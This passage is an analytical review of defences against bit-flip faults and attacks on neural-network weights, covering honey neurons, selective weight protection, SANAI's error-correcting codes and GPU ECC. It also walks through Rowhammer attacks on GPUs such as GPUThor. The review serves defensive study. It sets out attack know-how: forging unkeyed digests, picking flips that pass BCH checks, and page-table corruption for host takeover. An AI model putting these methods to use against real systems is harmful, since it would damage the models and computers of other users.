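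Kummer and colleagues tried making 1%, 5% or 10% of the neurons honey neurons. A clean copy of the honey neurons' weights takes up about the same percentage of the network's storage, which for a large matrix is far more than the hashes need.

Kummer and colleagues estimate that hashing takes about a tenth as long as a very simple graph layer takes to process 32 small graphs at once. They call this negligible, but it seems too large to be called that for networks of that size. The percentage falls for larger matrices and for graphs with more nodes, because hashing covers only the weights while the layer must process every node.

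One experiment tested how long a layer digest has to be by making 1, 5 or 10 random flips in matrices of different sizes. A one-byte digest missed 0.66%, 0.44% and 0.22% of these cases, respectively. The expected rate is 1 in 256, or 0.39%, for any number of flips, and with about a thousand trials per setting, chance can easily explain the differences. Digests of two or more bytes missed nothing. A one-byte Pearson hash would have caught every case with only one flip by design, which a shortened BLAKE2b digest does not guarantee.

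A longer digest matters more against deliberate forgery. BLAKE2b can take a secret key, but Kummer and colleagues do not mention one. Without a key, an attacker who knows the weights can try sets of damaging flips on another computer until one leaves the four-byte digest unchanged. This would take about 4.3 billion attempts on average, which is well within reach of a determined attacker.

### Crossfire, RADAR and NeuroPots under attack

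Kummer and colleagues compared the three defences on a five-layer graph network with 8-bit weights, using six collections of molecules. They attacked it with progressive bit search and with their own attack for graph networks, which is designed to make the network give the same output for different graphs. Each attack flipped between 5 and 55 bits. All three defences detected nearly every attack, but they differed in how many flips they found and how often they restored the original network exactly. The figures below are averages of the published results for the six collections.

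| Defence | Flips detected, progressive bit search | Exact restoration | Flips detected, graph attack | Exact restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossfire | 96% | 59% | 96% | 31% |
| NeuroPots | 79% | 39% | 46% | 9% |
| RADAR, groups of 16 | 93% | 0% | 82% | 0% |

NeuroPots did much worse against the graph attack, presumably because that attack targets different weaknesses from those the honey neurons imitate. RADAR never restored the exact network because it sets whole groups of weights to zero.

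For the graph attack, Kummer and colleagues report that only Crossfire detected over 90% of the flips, and that it restored over 99% of the prediction quality for up to 55 flips. The results for individual collections are more mixed. On one of the two toxicity collections, Crossfire detected 89% of the flips and RADAR 95%, and both restored the network's original quality. On the largest collection, the quality score was 0.21 before the attack, 0.19 after repair by Crossfire and 0.20 after repair by RADAR.

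Crossfire's advantage was greatest on a dataset for predicting which molecules inhibit HIV. It restored the original score of 0.71, while RADAR reached only 0.58 (guessing gives 0.5). The comparison somewhat favours Crossfire, because the researchers tuned the settings of Crossfire and NeuroPots but tested RADAR with only one group size.

Preparing a network for Crossfire may make it more vulnerable to attack before repair. RADAR leaves the original weights unchanged, so its results before repair show how an unmodified network responds. On the HIV collection, progressive bit search reduced the score to 0.66 for the unmodified network and to 0.55 for the network with Crossfire. Kummer and colleagues conclude that Crossfire does not significantly increase vulnerability, but they set the significance threshold at 0.001. Their test gave a p-value of 0.005, which would be significant at the usual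 threshold of 0.05.

Neither attack in these experiments tried to avoid the prepared weights. Kummer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker might leave the zeros alone, but argue that this would force the attacker to use less damaging flips. An attacker could also change weights outside the honey neurons while keeping them within the layer's normal range, for example by flipping the second-highest bit of −40 to get −104 in a layer whose weights range from −110 to 110. Crossfire would still detect and locate the change, but could then only set the weight to zero.

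## Protecting selected weights and bits

NeuroPots and Crossfire keep exact copies of a few weights that they have made attractive to attackers. A defender can also leave the network unchanged, look for the weights or bits where errors do the most damage, and protect only those. This could greatly reduce the overhead of protection, because some errors do far more damage than others. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers. In many of them, up to 100,000 random flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, but two chosen flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by 99.8%.

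Finding the critical weights is the hard part. The convolutional layers of VGG19, an image classifier, have about 20 million weights of 32 bits each, so testing every single-bit flip would take 640 million trials. For *Aspis* (2024), Schmedding, Yang and colleagues ran more than 26,000 trials, which took over six years of machine time. At that rate, testing every flip would take about 150,000 years of machine time. A random sample of 1,000 flips is enough to estimate how often a flip does harm, but it leaves nearly all the weights untested.

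### Ranking weights by gradient and size

Schmedding and colleagues study soft errors in main memory. They assume the memory already corrects single wrong bits, so they flip two or three bits in the same 32-bit weight. They score each weight as HASHTAG does, by squaring the product of the weight and its gradient, but they rank individual weights instead of combining the scores by layer. The score comes from research on shrinking networks, where it estimates how much the loss would change if a weight became zero.

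In VGG19, the researchers flipped two bits in each of the 500 top-ranked weights, one weight at a time. In 98% of these trials the network misclassified nearly every image, compared with 5.3% of trials on randomly chosen weights. The figures were 65.4% and 2.7% for Inception v3, and 71.4% and 2.0% for ResNet-50. Targeting the 100 largest weights was much less effective, ruining the network in 1% to 12% of trials.

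Most of the top-ranked weights were in early layers. In VGG19 trained on ImageNet, 95.8% of the 1,728 weights in the first layer ranked in the network's top 1%. Later layers also had critical weights, and the location of critical weights depended on the training data. Most of ResNet-50's were in early layers when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and in later layers when it was trained on ImageNet. A defender therefore has to repeat the ranking after retraining.

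The success rates for top-ranked weights are higher than random bit flips should produce. A 32-bit floating-point number has 23 fraction bits. If two bits are flipped at random, there is a 38% chance that both are among the lowest 20 of these, which changes the weight by less than an eighth of its value. Such a small change to one weight seems unlikely to ruin a network, so the flipped bits may not have been chosen uniformly at random.

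For randomly chosen weights, the position of the bit probably matters more than the choice of weight. About 6% of random pairs include the top exponent bit, which is close to the share of trials that ruined VGG19. All the weights in the three ImageNet networks are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so this bit is 0 in all of them, and flipping it makes any nonzero weight enormous. A program could repair all such flips exactly, without storing any extra data, by setting the bit to 0 in every weight before use.

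### Three copies of the most important weights

The Aspis software keeps two extra copies of each selected weight. Before every batch of images, it compares the three versions and restores the value that at least two of them share. The user chooses what fraction of the weights to protect. The table gives the ranges for three networks on two data sets, with two-bit faults for the unprotected networks. A failure is a trial in which the fault led to misclassification.

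| Protection | Failures, random weights | Failures, top-ranked weights | Added running time | Added memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0–4.5% | 25.8–71.4% | – | – |
| Aspis, 1% of weights | 1.2–3.2% | 0% | 0.8–1.8% | 21–25 MB |
| Aspis, 10% of weights | 1.2–2.7% | 0% | 0.9–1.9% | 211–257 MB |
| Aspis, all weights | 0% | 0% | 2.3–4.0% | 2.0–2.5 GB |
| Ranger | 1.3–2.8% | 3.0–6.6% | 0.6–1.6% | 13–18 MB |

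For unprotected VGG19 on ImageNet, this comparison gives failure rates of 2.02% and 71.4%. These are identical to the ResNet-50 figures and differ from the 5.3% and 98% in the ranking experiment, so one set is probably a mistake.

The zeros for top-ranked weights follow from the design, because every fault hit a weight that had copies. With random faults, only about one in 100 lands in the protected 1%, so on average this protection can reduce the failure rate by at most about one percentage point. The same caution applies to a simulation of a car following a straight road. Faults in important weights caused crashes in 12% of runs without protection, 0.4% with Ranger and none with Aspis. Random faults caused crashes in 5.8% of unprotected runs, but Schmedding and colleagues don't report a result for Aspis with random faults.

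The running times are for batches of 256 or 512 images. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, protecting 1% of the weights added 1.4% to the running time. For a batch of 512, that is about as long as the network takes to process seven images. Part of this overhead is one-time set-up, but the percentage would still be far higher in a car that processes one camera frame at a time.

The memory overhead is a small percentage because it is measured against all the memory in use. For VGG19 on ImageNet, protecting 1% of the weights took 21 MB, which is 0.09% of the memory in use but 26% of the size of the convolution weights. That is about 105 bytes per protected weight, although two copies of a 32-bit weight take only eight bytes.

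Addresses must take up most of the remaining storage. PyTorch, the software library used here, stores each scattered entry with four 8-byte coordinates. Aspis keeps three lists of these entries, two for the copies and one to mark the protected positions. With a 4-byte value per entry, each protected position takes 3 × (32 + 4) = 108 bytes, which is very close to the measured figure.

Plain copies of all the weights need no coordinates and took up only about 240 MB, but they increased the running time by 121% to 299%. Most of this slowdown must come from the way the software handles the copies, because comparing them takes little computation. For a batch of 256 images, the check needs about 40 million comparisons, while VGG19 performs about 5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations.

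### Copying or encoding sign bits

Galil and colleagues protect only the sign bits of selected weights. They choose these with the same ranking that they use for an attack called Deep Neural Lesion. In floating-point format, flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. The gradient of a fully trained network is close to zero, so the increase in loss depends mainly on the curvature H:

ΔL ≈ ½ · (−2θ)² · H = 2θ²H

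If H is similar for all the weights in a layer, flipping the signs of the largest weights does the most damage, so the attack targets those weights in the first ten layers. It flips at most one per filter because two flips in the same filter can partly cancel. It needs no data or gradients, yet ten flips reduced accuracy by more than 60% in 43 of the 48 classifiers.

Restricting the search to early layers is essential for some networks. In ShuffleNetV2, flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced accuracy by 0.13%, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. This may be one reason Schmedding and colleagues had little success with size alone.

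Galil and colleagues propose protecting the highest-scoring sign bits by storing several copies and taking a majority vote, or by adding an error-correcting code. They tested the selection against progressive bit search with up to ten flips. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network lost.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% of weights protected |
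|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |

Protecting 0.001% of the weights reduced ResNet-18's accuracy loss by only a third, though Galil and colleagues write that it halves the attack's impact on both ResNets. They also write that protecting 1% nullifies the attack on every network, but MobileNetV2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy at that level. Three bit flips are enough to ruin MobileNetV2, so an attacker needs to find only a few unprotected bits.

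Protecting large weights first is harder to justify for 8-bit weights in two's complement. Flipping the top bit changes large and small weights by the same amount, and most of the flips that Li and colleagues recorded hit small weights. For networks in this format, choosing early layers probably matters more than choosing large weights.

### Remembering which weights are protected

Protecting scattered weights also requires storing their locations. In ResNet-18, 1% of the weights is 116,895 weights. Storing a one-byte copy and a 32-bit index for each takes about 585 KB, or 5% of the size of an 8-bit model, and the indices take up four fifths of that. A mask with one bit for every weight in the network takes 1.46 MB, or 12.5%. The mask is smaller than a list of indices only if the defender protects more than one weight in 32.

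The program can shorten the list by storing the distance from each protected weight to the next. The average distance is 100, so one byte is usually enough, and the total falls to roughly 250 KB. The total can't fall much further, because recording the positions of a randomly scattered 1% of the weights takes at least about 118 KB, or one byte per protected weight, with any encoding.

For sign bits, the index is an even larger share of the total. Two extra copies of 100,000 sign bits take 25 KB, while their 32-bit indices take 400 KB. A Hamming code with seven check bits for every 64 sign bits would cover all 11.7 million sign bits of ResNet-18 with 160 KB, or 1.4% of the model. That is less storage than listing the most important 1% takes, but the program has to check the whole network and can repair only one wrong sign bit per group.

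The index also needs protection, because an error in it may make the program overwrite a correct weight with the copy of a different one.

Larger units make the record much smaller. One bit per group of 512 weights takes 2.9 KB for ResNet-18, and one bit per layer takes three bytes for its 21 layers.

### Whole layers, but only their top bits

SANAI selects whole layers and protects only the top three or four of the eight bit planes in them. With the top four intact, errors in the remaining bits can change a weight by at most 15 steps. In the basic version, Rahaman and colleagues flip 2% of the bits in one layer at a time and measure how much accuracy drops. They then protect the most sensitive layers first, up to a limit, usually 20% of the weights but 40% for ImageNet networks. The most sensitive layers are often small, which keeps the overhead down.

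In one experiment, weights were scored individually, and every layer containing any of the top 1% was protected. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this selected 14 layers, which held 24.8% of the weights. At a bit error rate of 6%, accuracy was 95.0% with protection and 15.0% without it. Protecting whole layers covers about 25 times as many weights as protecting only the top 1%, but it avoids the long index needed to locate individual weights.

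Rahaman and colleagues conclude that protecting more weights brings no gain. When they extended protection to 56.5% of the weights, accuracy at the same error rate fell to 79.1%, but in that run errors could also reach some of the bits that held the check bits. In another comparison, though, increasing the protected share from 19.3% to 52.8% raised accuracy slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0% at a 6% error rate and from 93.1% to 95.0% at 12%.

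### 88 check bits for every 48

SANAI uses a BCH code, an error-correcting code that can repair several wrong bits. Each codeword protects 48 bits, such as the top four bits of 12 weights, with 88 check bits, and the code can correct any 12 errors. It comes from a longer code with 127 bits, 50 of them for data, which leaves only 77 true check bits. The other 11 are presumably padding.

The check bits take up nearly twice as much space as the bits they protect. If SANAI protects three bit planes in 20% of the weights, it needs

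0.2 × 3 × 88/48 = 1.1 check bits

for every weight in the network, or nearly 14% of an 8-bit model. To avoid adding memory, SANAI hides them in the low-order bits of carriers, which are layers that tolerate small changes to their weights.

The space in the carriers limits how much of the network SANAI can protect. Each carrier weight can hold five check bits. If SANAI protects a share ρ of the weights and K bit planes, the check bits fit as long as

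ρ × K × 88/48 ≤ 5 × (1 − ρ).

The largest possible ρ is 47.6% for three bit planes, which is the ceiling of about 48% that Rahaman and colleagues report. For four bit planes it is 40.5%. Networks with 4-bit weights cannot be protected this way, because the check bits would take up about 70% of the model's bits and the carriers have room for only 18%.

Rahaman and colleagues state that embedding moves a carrier weight by at most one low-bit step. That is possible with one hidden bit per weight but not with five, because five bits can form 32 patterns and the nearest value with the right pattern can be 16 steps away. These larger changes seem to do little harm, since the CIFAR networks kept their original accuracy to two decimal places when there were no errors.

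A secret key controls how SANAI hides the check bits. In the simplest version, the key generates random-looking bits, and SANAI XORs each check bit with one of them and writes the result into the lowest bit of a weight. Someone with the wrong key reads random check bits and can't repair the network. At a 3% bit error rate, ResNet-18 was 94.7% accurate on CIFAR-10 with the correct key and 44.6% accurate with a wrong one.

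### Spreading chosen flips over many codewords

Like RADAR's interleaving, SANAI's keyed interleaving separates neighbouring weights. It assigns them to different codewords. Rahaman and colleagues tested it against progressive bit search, using a lighter code to protect 10% of the weights. This code has 32 check bits for 96 data bits and corrects four errors.

On CIFAR-10, 500 bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 10.1%. When each codeword covered neighbouring weights, 22 codewords had more than four errors, the worst had 14, and accuracy stayed at 10.1%. With keyed interleaving and the same flips, no codeword had more than three errors, and repair raised accuracy to 94.9%.

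Other networks did not recover as well. With SANAI, ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet was 75.4% after 100 flips but only 1.5% after 500. SANAI repaired every codeword after the 500 flips, but the attack had also damaged weights in the unprotected 90%. On CIFAR-10, even the stronger code raised the accuracy of two compact classifiers, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, to only 64.1% and 10.3%, respectively.

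Layer size also limits interleaving, because SANAI shuffles weights only within each layer. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has 1,728 weights, which make only 72 codewords in the lighter code. If an attacker flipped 100 random protected bits there, about one codeword on average would have more than four errors. With 400 flips, about two thirds of the codewords would, and the attacker would not need the key. Shuffling across layers or using the stronger code in small layers would help.

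For language models, Rahaman and colleagues use the stronger code with 12 weights per codeword. Each codeword then contains only 12 sign bits, so the code can repair any attack that flips only sign bits, however many it flips. SANAI also repaired the damage from 160 flips by SilentStriker, an attack that keeps a model's text fluent.

An attacker has to flip at least two bits in one of a codeword's weights to overload it. Rahaman and colleagues tried this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Repair removed the effect of 1,300 flips made without the key, but 650 flips made with the key raised perplexity from 17.65 to 1,170.

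The guarantee for sign bits covers only the protected layers. When Rahaman and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen2-0.5B by the size of their weights instead of using gradients, they missed the layer under attack. Ten flips reduced the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 45.6% to 25.8%, about the level of guessing. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model, protecting 20% of the weights left out the attacked layer, but protecting 30% covered it. The adaptive sign-bit attacker in their tests searched only the most fragile layer, which SANAI protected. An attacker who searched elsewhere could do better.

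### Accuracy under random errors

Rahaman and colleagues claim that SANAI keeps accuracy within about one percentage point of the original at bit error rates up to 12%, but some of the image networks they tested lose more.

| Network and data | No errors | 6% bit error rate | 12% bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.0% | 75.7% |
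| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.8% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 86.6% | 85.4% | 83.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.6% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 62.0% | 53.2% |

The highest random-error rate tested on language models was 8%. At that rate, perplexity rose from 6.19 without errors to 6.20 for Llama-2-13B, but from 68 to 1,746 for DistilGPT-2, the smallest model.

Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of the code. On ResNet-50 with 23.4% of the weights protected, accuracy at a 12% error rate was 0.1% with a code that corrects four errors, 9.2% with one that corrects eight, and 77.3% with one that corrects twelve. A longer code that corrects 20 errors did slightly worse, at 75.7%, because it corrects a smaller fraction of the bits in each codeword.

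Earlier schemes also hide check bits in the weights, but keep those bits close to the data they protect. Rahaman and colleagues compared SANAI with published results for five of these schemes under bursts of errors, averaged over eight combinations of network and data set. At a 6% error rate, SANAI kept 97% of the original accuracy. E3-CODE-H kept 94%, the weaker E3-CODE 72%, value-aware parity 58%, opportunistic parity 6%, and weight nulling, which sets damaged weights to zero, 1%.

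SANAI's small lead over E3-CODE-H comes mainly from compact networks. On ImageNet, SANAI kept 99% of MobileNetV2's accuracy and 91% of EfficientNet-B0's, compared with 92% and 83% for E3-CODE-H. For ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, E3-CODE-H kept about one percentage point more. The two methods were also tested on different trained versions of the networks, and SANAI's versions had higher clean accuracy in most cases.

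### When errors reach the carriers

The main results for random errors depend on the strong assumption that errors affect the protected layers but not the carriers. If SANAI protects 20% of the weights, a "12% bit error rate" therefore affects only about 2.4% of the bits in the network.

Rahaman and colleagues argue that this assumption fits reduced voltage and Rowhammer. But reduced voltage would also affect the carriers unless they had a separate power supply, and a Rowhammer attacker can look for vulnerable cells anywhere. If part of the memory is reliable, an engineer could store the sensitive layers there without needing a code for them. That would require a smaller amount of reliable memory than keeping all the carriers free of errors.

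The assumption also determines how many errors the code has to correct. If the check bits are error-free, errors can occur only in the 48 data bits. At a 12% error rate, a codeword then has about six errors on average, and only about 0.35% of codewords have more than the 12 that the code can correct. If errors also occur in the 77 true check bits, the average rises to 15, and about three quarters of the codewords can't be corrected.

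Rahaman and colleagues ran one test in which errors also hit the carriers. At a 12% error rate, ResNet-18 was 89.3% accurate on CIFAR-10 with interleaved check bits, 78.8% with check bits in their original order and 10.8% without protection. They attribute the 89.3% to interleaving, which spreads the errors over many codewords. But independent random errors are already spread evenly, so changing the order of the bits should make no difference.

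The 89.3% is also surprising because SANAI does not repair the carriers' own top bits. About 12% of their sign bits should therefore be wrong, in layers that hold about 80% of the weights. A network with that much damage should perform close to random guessing. Perhaps the errors in this test hit only the carriers' low-order bits.

Results for the language model Qwen2.5-7B also suggest that keeping check bits free of errors matters. When the carriers were error-free, the model's perplexity stayed at 7.72 at a 6% error rate. In the exam tests, some check bits did not fit in the carriers and had to go in the protected layers, where errors could reach them. At the same error rate, the model's MMLU score fell from 77.9% to 51.9%. Perplexity and exam scores are different measures, but Rahaman and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the exposed check bits.

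### The checker on the chip

The 0.41% extra chip area is for a simpler circuit that detects errors but does not repair them. It reads blocks of 16 consecutive weights and checks the top seven bits of each weight against 14 check bits, which are stored in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. If one to four bits in a block are wrong, the circuit raises a flag, and software repairs them with the stronger code. Storing the check bits separately would take 1.22 MB for ResNet-18.

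The circuit causes no delays because it only observes the weights on their way to the computing units. Rahaman and colleagues decided against repair on the chip because it would have required a 140 KB buffer, as large as all the weights of their test network, and would have silently written wrong values into 47% of the blocks with three errors. The 0.41% applies to an accelerator that reads one weight at a time. An accelerator that reads many weights per cycle would need several checkers.

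This circuit also combines its check bits with a secret stream, and Rahaman and colleagues argue that an attacker can't forge them without the secret. But a BCH code is linear, so the check bits that must flip with a given set of data bits depend only on the positions of those data bits, and the secret stream cancels out. An attacker who knows the layout can therefore choose five bits in a block whose flips leave the check satisfied. There are roughly 15,000 such combinations per block, and about half of them include a top bit. Flipping five exact bits with Rowhammer would be very difficult, but the circuit's threat model also includes compromised software that can write to the weights, and such software could easily make five exact changes.

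## Error-correcting codes in GPU memory

Selective protection requires ranking the weights, recording their positions and guessing what an attacker will target. Error-correcting codes (ECC) in memory hardware require none of this because they add check bits to every small word, whether it holds a weight, an activation or part of a program. ECC has long been used against soft errors, and in 2025 NVIDIA recommended it against Rowhammer attacks on its GPUs. In August 2026, researchers showed that an attacker can bypass it.

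### One error corrected, two detected

The usual code for memory is a Hamming code with one extra check bit. In a Hamming code, the bits of a word, including the check bits, are numbered from 1. Each check covers the positions whose binary number has a 1 in a particular place, so if a single bit is wrong, the failed checks give its position in binary. The extra bit makes the number of 1s in the whole word even. A single wrong bit makes that number odd, and a second makes it even again.

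A word with seven numbered bits is enough to show what happens:

- If bit 5 flips, the failed checks give 101, which is 5 in binary, and the parity is wrong. The decoder flips bit 5 back.
- If bits 3 and 5 flip, the failed checks give 011 ⊕ 101 = 110, which is 6. But the parity is right, which is impossible with a single error, so the decoder raises an alarm and leaves bit 6 alone.
- If bits 1, 3 and 5 flip, the failed checks give 001 ⊕ 011 ⊕ 101 = 111, which is 7, and the parity is wrong. A single error in bit 7 would look exactly the same. The decoder flips bit 7, which was correct, and counts the word as repaired although it now has four wrong bits.

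For 64 data bits, the code needs seven check bits to locate a flipped bit and one more for overall parity, a storage overhead of 12.5%. Some triple errors give a position that doesn't exist, so the decoder reports an error. It treats more than half of random triple errors as single errors.

### Capacity and speed on NVIDIA's cards

NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code it uses. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), whose *GPUThor* attack got past this code, conclude that the cards they studied, which use GDDR6 graphics memory, store two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data, an overhead of 6.25%. They think each check byte covers 16 of the 32 bytes, and corrects one error and detects two. They infer this partly from cases in which the card corrected two bit flips within 32 bytes at once.

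This account can't be quite right. For 16 bytes (128 bits) of data, the decoder needs eight check bits to locate a single-bit error and a ninth for parity. With only eight, it must mistake some double errors for single ones or miss them. Either the code has this gap, or it combines the 16 check bits over all 32 bytes in a way that the researchers could not see from outside.

The loss of capacity is easier to check. In *Different VRAM Capacity on Two RTX A6000 GPUs (PNY vs. NVIDIA)*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asks why two cards of the same model report different amounts of memory. They differed because only one had ECC on. That card reported 46,068 MiB and the other 49,140 MiB. The difference of 3,072 MiB is exactly one sixteenth of each card's 48 GiB.

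ECC slows the A6000 because the GPU keeps the check bits in a separate region of memory and has to fetch them as well as the data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured up to 12% less memory bandwidth and a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. For random faults, the slowdown can be worth accepting, since Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues could duplicate GPU kernels with far less overhead when the memory had ECC.

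Other cards have a second kind of ECC, called on-die ECC, which is built into the memory chips and works by default. Lin and colleagues list the A100 and H100, which use a stacked memory called HBM, and the RTX 5090, which uses GDDR7. The 10% figure is for the A6000, so the overhead on these cards could differ.

### GPUHammer

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues attacked four of the A6000's 384 memory banks and produced eight bit flips. They tried four of these flips on five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit floating-point weights.

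Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. In this format, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One such flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.3% to less than 0.1%. The other two flips hit fraction bits, and neither reduced any network's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

These are the most damaging results of 50 attempts per network, each of which flipped a bit in a different weight. But the attacker didn't need to search for a sensitive weight, because on average the most damaging of the first eight attempts removed more than 99% of a network's accuracy.

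ECC would have corrected all eight flips because no two were in the same row of memory. NVIDIA therefore urged customers to turn it on, as The Hacker News (2025) reported in July. ECC is optional on the A6000 and, according to Lin and colleagues, off by default.

### Attacks on page tables

Three attacks published in 2026 targeted GPU page tables instead. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical memory locations, and a GPU keeps its page tables in the same memory as the weights. A flipped bit in an entry can make it point to the wrong location. If the attacker can use that location to control other entries, they can read and write all of the GPU's memory.

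The three attacks are *GPUBreach* (2026), by Lin, Yan and colleagues, and GDDRHammer and GeForge, by two other teams. All three can also reach the host computer's main memory. GDDRHammer and GeForge did so with the IOMMU switched off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. GPUBreach gained full control of the host even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver.

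ECC still stopped these attacks because they produced few flips, from 18 per gigabyte for GeForge to 758 for GDDRHammer. But the GPUBreach team, quoted in Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, had already warned that ECC was "not a foolproof mitigation" and pointed out that desktop and laptop GPUs don't offer it.

### GPUThor without ECC

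GPUThor produces far more bit flips than the earlier attacks. Lin and colleagues tested it on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. They first attacked four banks on each card with ECC off and counted how many flips fell close together.

| Card | Flips per GB | Double flips within 16 bytes | Double flips within 32 bytes | Triple flips within 16 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 32 | 0 |
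| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 27 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 621 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 102 | 0 |

The most vulnerable card comes fairly close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte that an earlier attack achieved on ordinary DDR4 memory.

In total, 387 double flips and two triple flips each fell within 16 bytes. ECC was off at the time, so these are predicted ECC failures. They involve only about 0.4% of the roughly 189,000 flips, so ECC would have corrected more than 99% of them but still failed hundreds of times.

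The attack produced no flips on the other cards the researchers tried, including the A10, the A30 with HBM2 memory, and several cards from the later Ada generation. However, they tested only 1 GB of memory on each, and a different access pattern might succeed. Lin and colleagues write that GPUThor works on every card they tested with GDDR6 and the same family of Ampere chips, but the A10 seems to be an exception.

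### GPUThor with ECC

The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not allow it. In four banks of the A6000, they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one triple error that it "corrected" to a wrong value. The count of 94 is closer to the table's 102 double flips within 32 bytes than to its 53 within 16 bytes. This may be another sign that the code doesn't treat the two 16-byte halves separately, although the two experiments did not necessarily produce the same flips.

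Detected errors occurred about once an hour. Each one ended every program on the GPU, including other users' programs, and left the card unusable until it was reset. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as a study of large GPU systems found, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. For the A5000, Lin and colleagues estimate one such error every 20 minutes.

After each detected error, the card normally replaces the affected row of memory with one of the eight spares in its bank. The ninth error in one bank came within 18 hours and set a flag that marks the card as defective, which would entitle its owner to a replacement.

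Detecting an error did not stop the corrupted data from doing harm, because programs on the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after ECC detected it and could use the data in that time. Lin and colleagues found that 26 of the 94 detected errors, and the triple error, were in positions where they could corrupt a page table in a way useful to an attacker. The triple error let them take full control of the host computer even with the IOMMU on, while a detected double error did so only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days, and the attack then gained access to the GPU's memory in less than two minutes.

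The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack takes full control of the host on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper shows this only for the A6000.

### NVIDIA's guidance after GPUThor

Lin and colleagues informed NVIDIA in April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a security notice in August. OSG (2026), a network that shares computing power among research institutions, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC but no longer considers it a sufficient defence, and a driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA also advises customers to turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, use data-centre cards where security matters more, and review who shares a GPU with whom.

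NVIDIA also advises customers to watch for corrected errors, unexpected resets and replaced rows. Such monitoring should expose a careless attacker, since GPUThor causes hundreds of single flips for every double one. However, Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors became unreliable after a few thousand errors and then largely stopped. A miscorrected triple error also doesn't trigger a row replacement, because the card treats it as an ordinary corrected error.

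Data-centre cards from the A100 onwards can limit the damage from a detected error to the program that used the data, so it is harder for an attacker to deny service to other users. This does not help against triple errors that the code miscorrects. On-die ECC can also handle only a limited number of errors, and researchers have broken it on DDR5, the current type of main memory.

### Why more flips defeat small units

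The number of double flips in the table is close to what chance would produce. If N flips fall at random on U units of memory, the expected number of pairs in the same unit is about

N² / (2U).

The A5000's four banks contain 16.8 million 16-byte units and had 94,389 flips, so the formula gives 266 pairs, compared with the 306 observed. For the A6000, it gives 49, compared with 53 observed.

The number of double errors grows with the square of the number of flips, so ten times as many flips cause a hundred times as many double errors. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the chance of any double error was about one in a million. ECC looked secure in 2025 because the attack was weak, and nobody had tested the code against a stronger one.

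The number of double flips falls roughly in proportion to the size of the protected unit. In the table, halving the unit from 32 to 16 bytes reduces the total from 782 to 387. Halving it again to 8 bytes, the 64-bit word of ordinary server memory, should still leave nearly 200 uncorrectable errors and would double the share of memory that the check bits take up.

Larger units can protect data much better if they pool their check bits. At the same overhead of 6.25%, a 256-byte block has 128 check bits. A BCH code, which SANAI uses, needs 12 check bits per correctable error at this length, so it could repair any ten errors in the block. Sixteen separate 16-byte units could repair up to 16 errors, but only if each fell in a different unit. At the A5000's flip rate, a 256-byte block has 0.09 flips on average, so more than ten would almost never occur by chance.

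Using 256-byte blocks would slow down memory access. A GPU reads memory in 32-byte pieces, and would have to fetch and decode the whole block to check any one of them. Changing a few bytes would require recomputing the check bits for the whole block. Weights suit large blocks better than most data do, because a network usually reads long runs of them in order and never changes them.

### The price of covering everything

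Uniform ECC uses as many check bits for a weight that hardly matters as for one that can ruin the network. Progressive bit search mostly flips the top bit of an 8-bit weight, but seven eighths of the bits ECC covers are lower bits. For the 11.7 million weights of that network, check bits at 6.25% take up about 730 KB. RADAR's signatures take up 5.6 KB, although they can't correct errors. The A6000 also reserves its 3 GiB regardless of what the memory holds, enough for about 275 copies of the network.

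The response to an error also doesn't depend on how much the affected bits matter. A double flip in the lowest bits of an unimportant weight stops every program on the A6000, although the network would have given the same answers. If bits flipped at random at the rate Liu and Chen tested, 3 in 10,000, about one 16-byte unit in 1,200 would have two or more wrong bits. A 1 GB language model would contain more than 50,000 such units and could not run with ECC, while the unprotected models in their tests survived at least 96% of trials.

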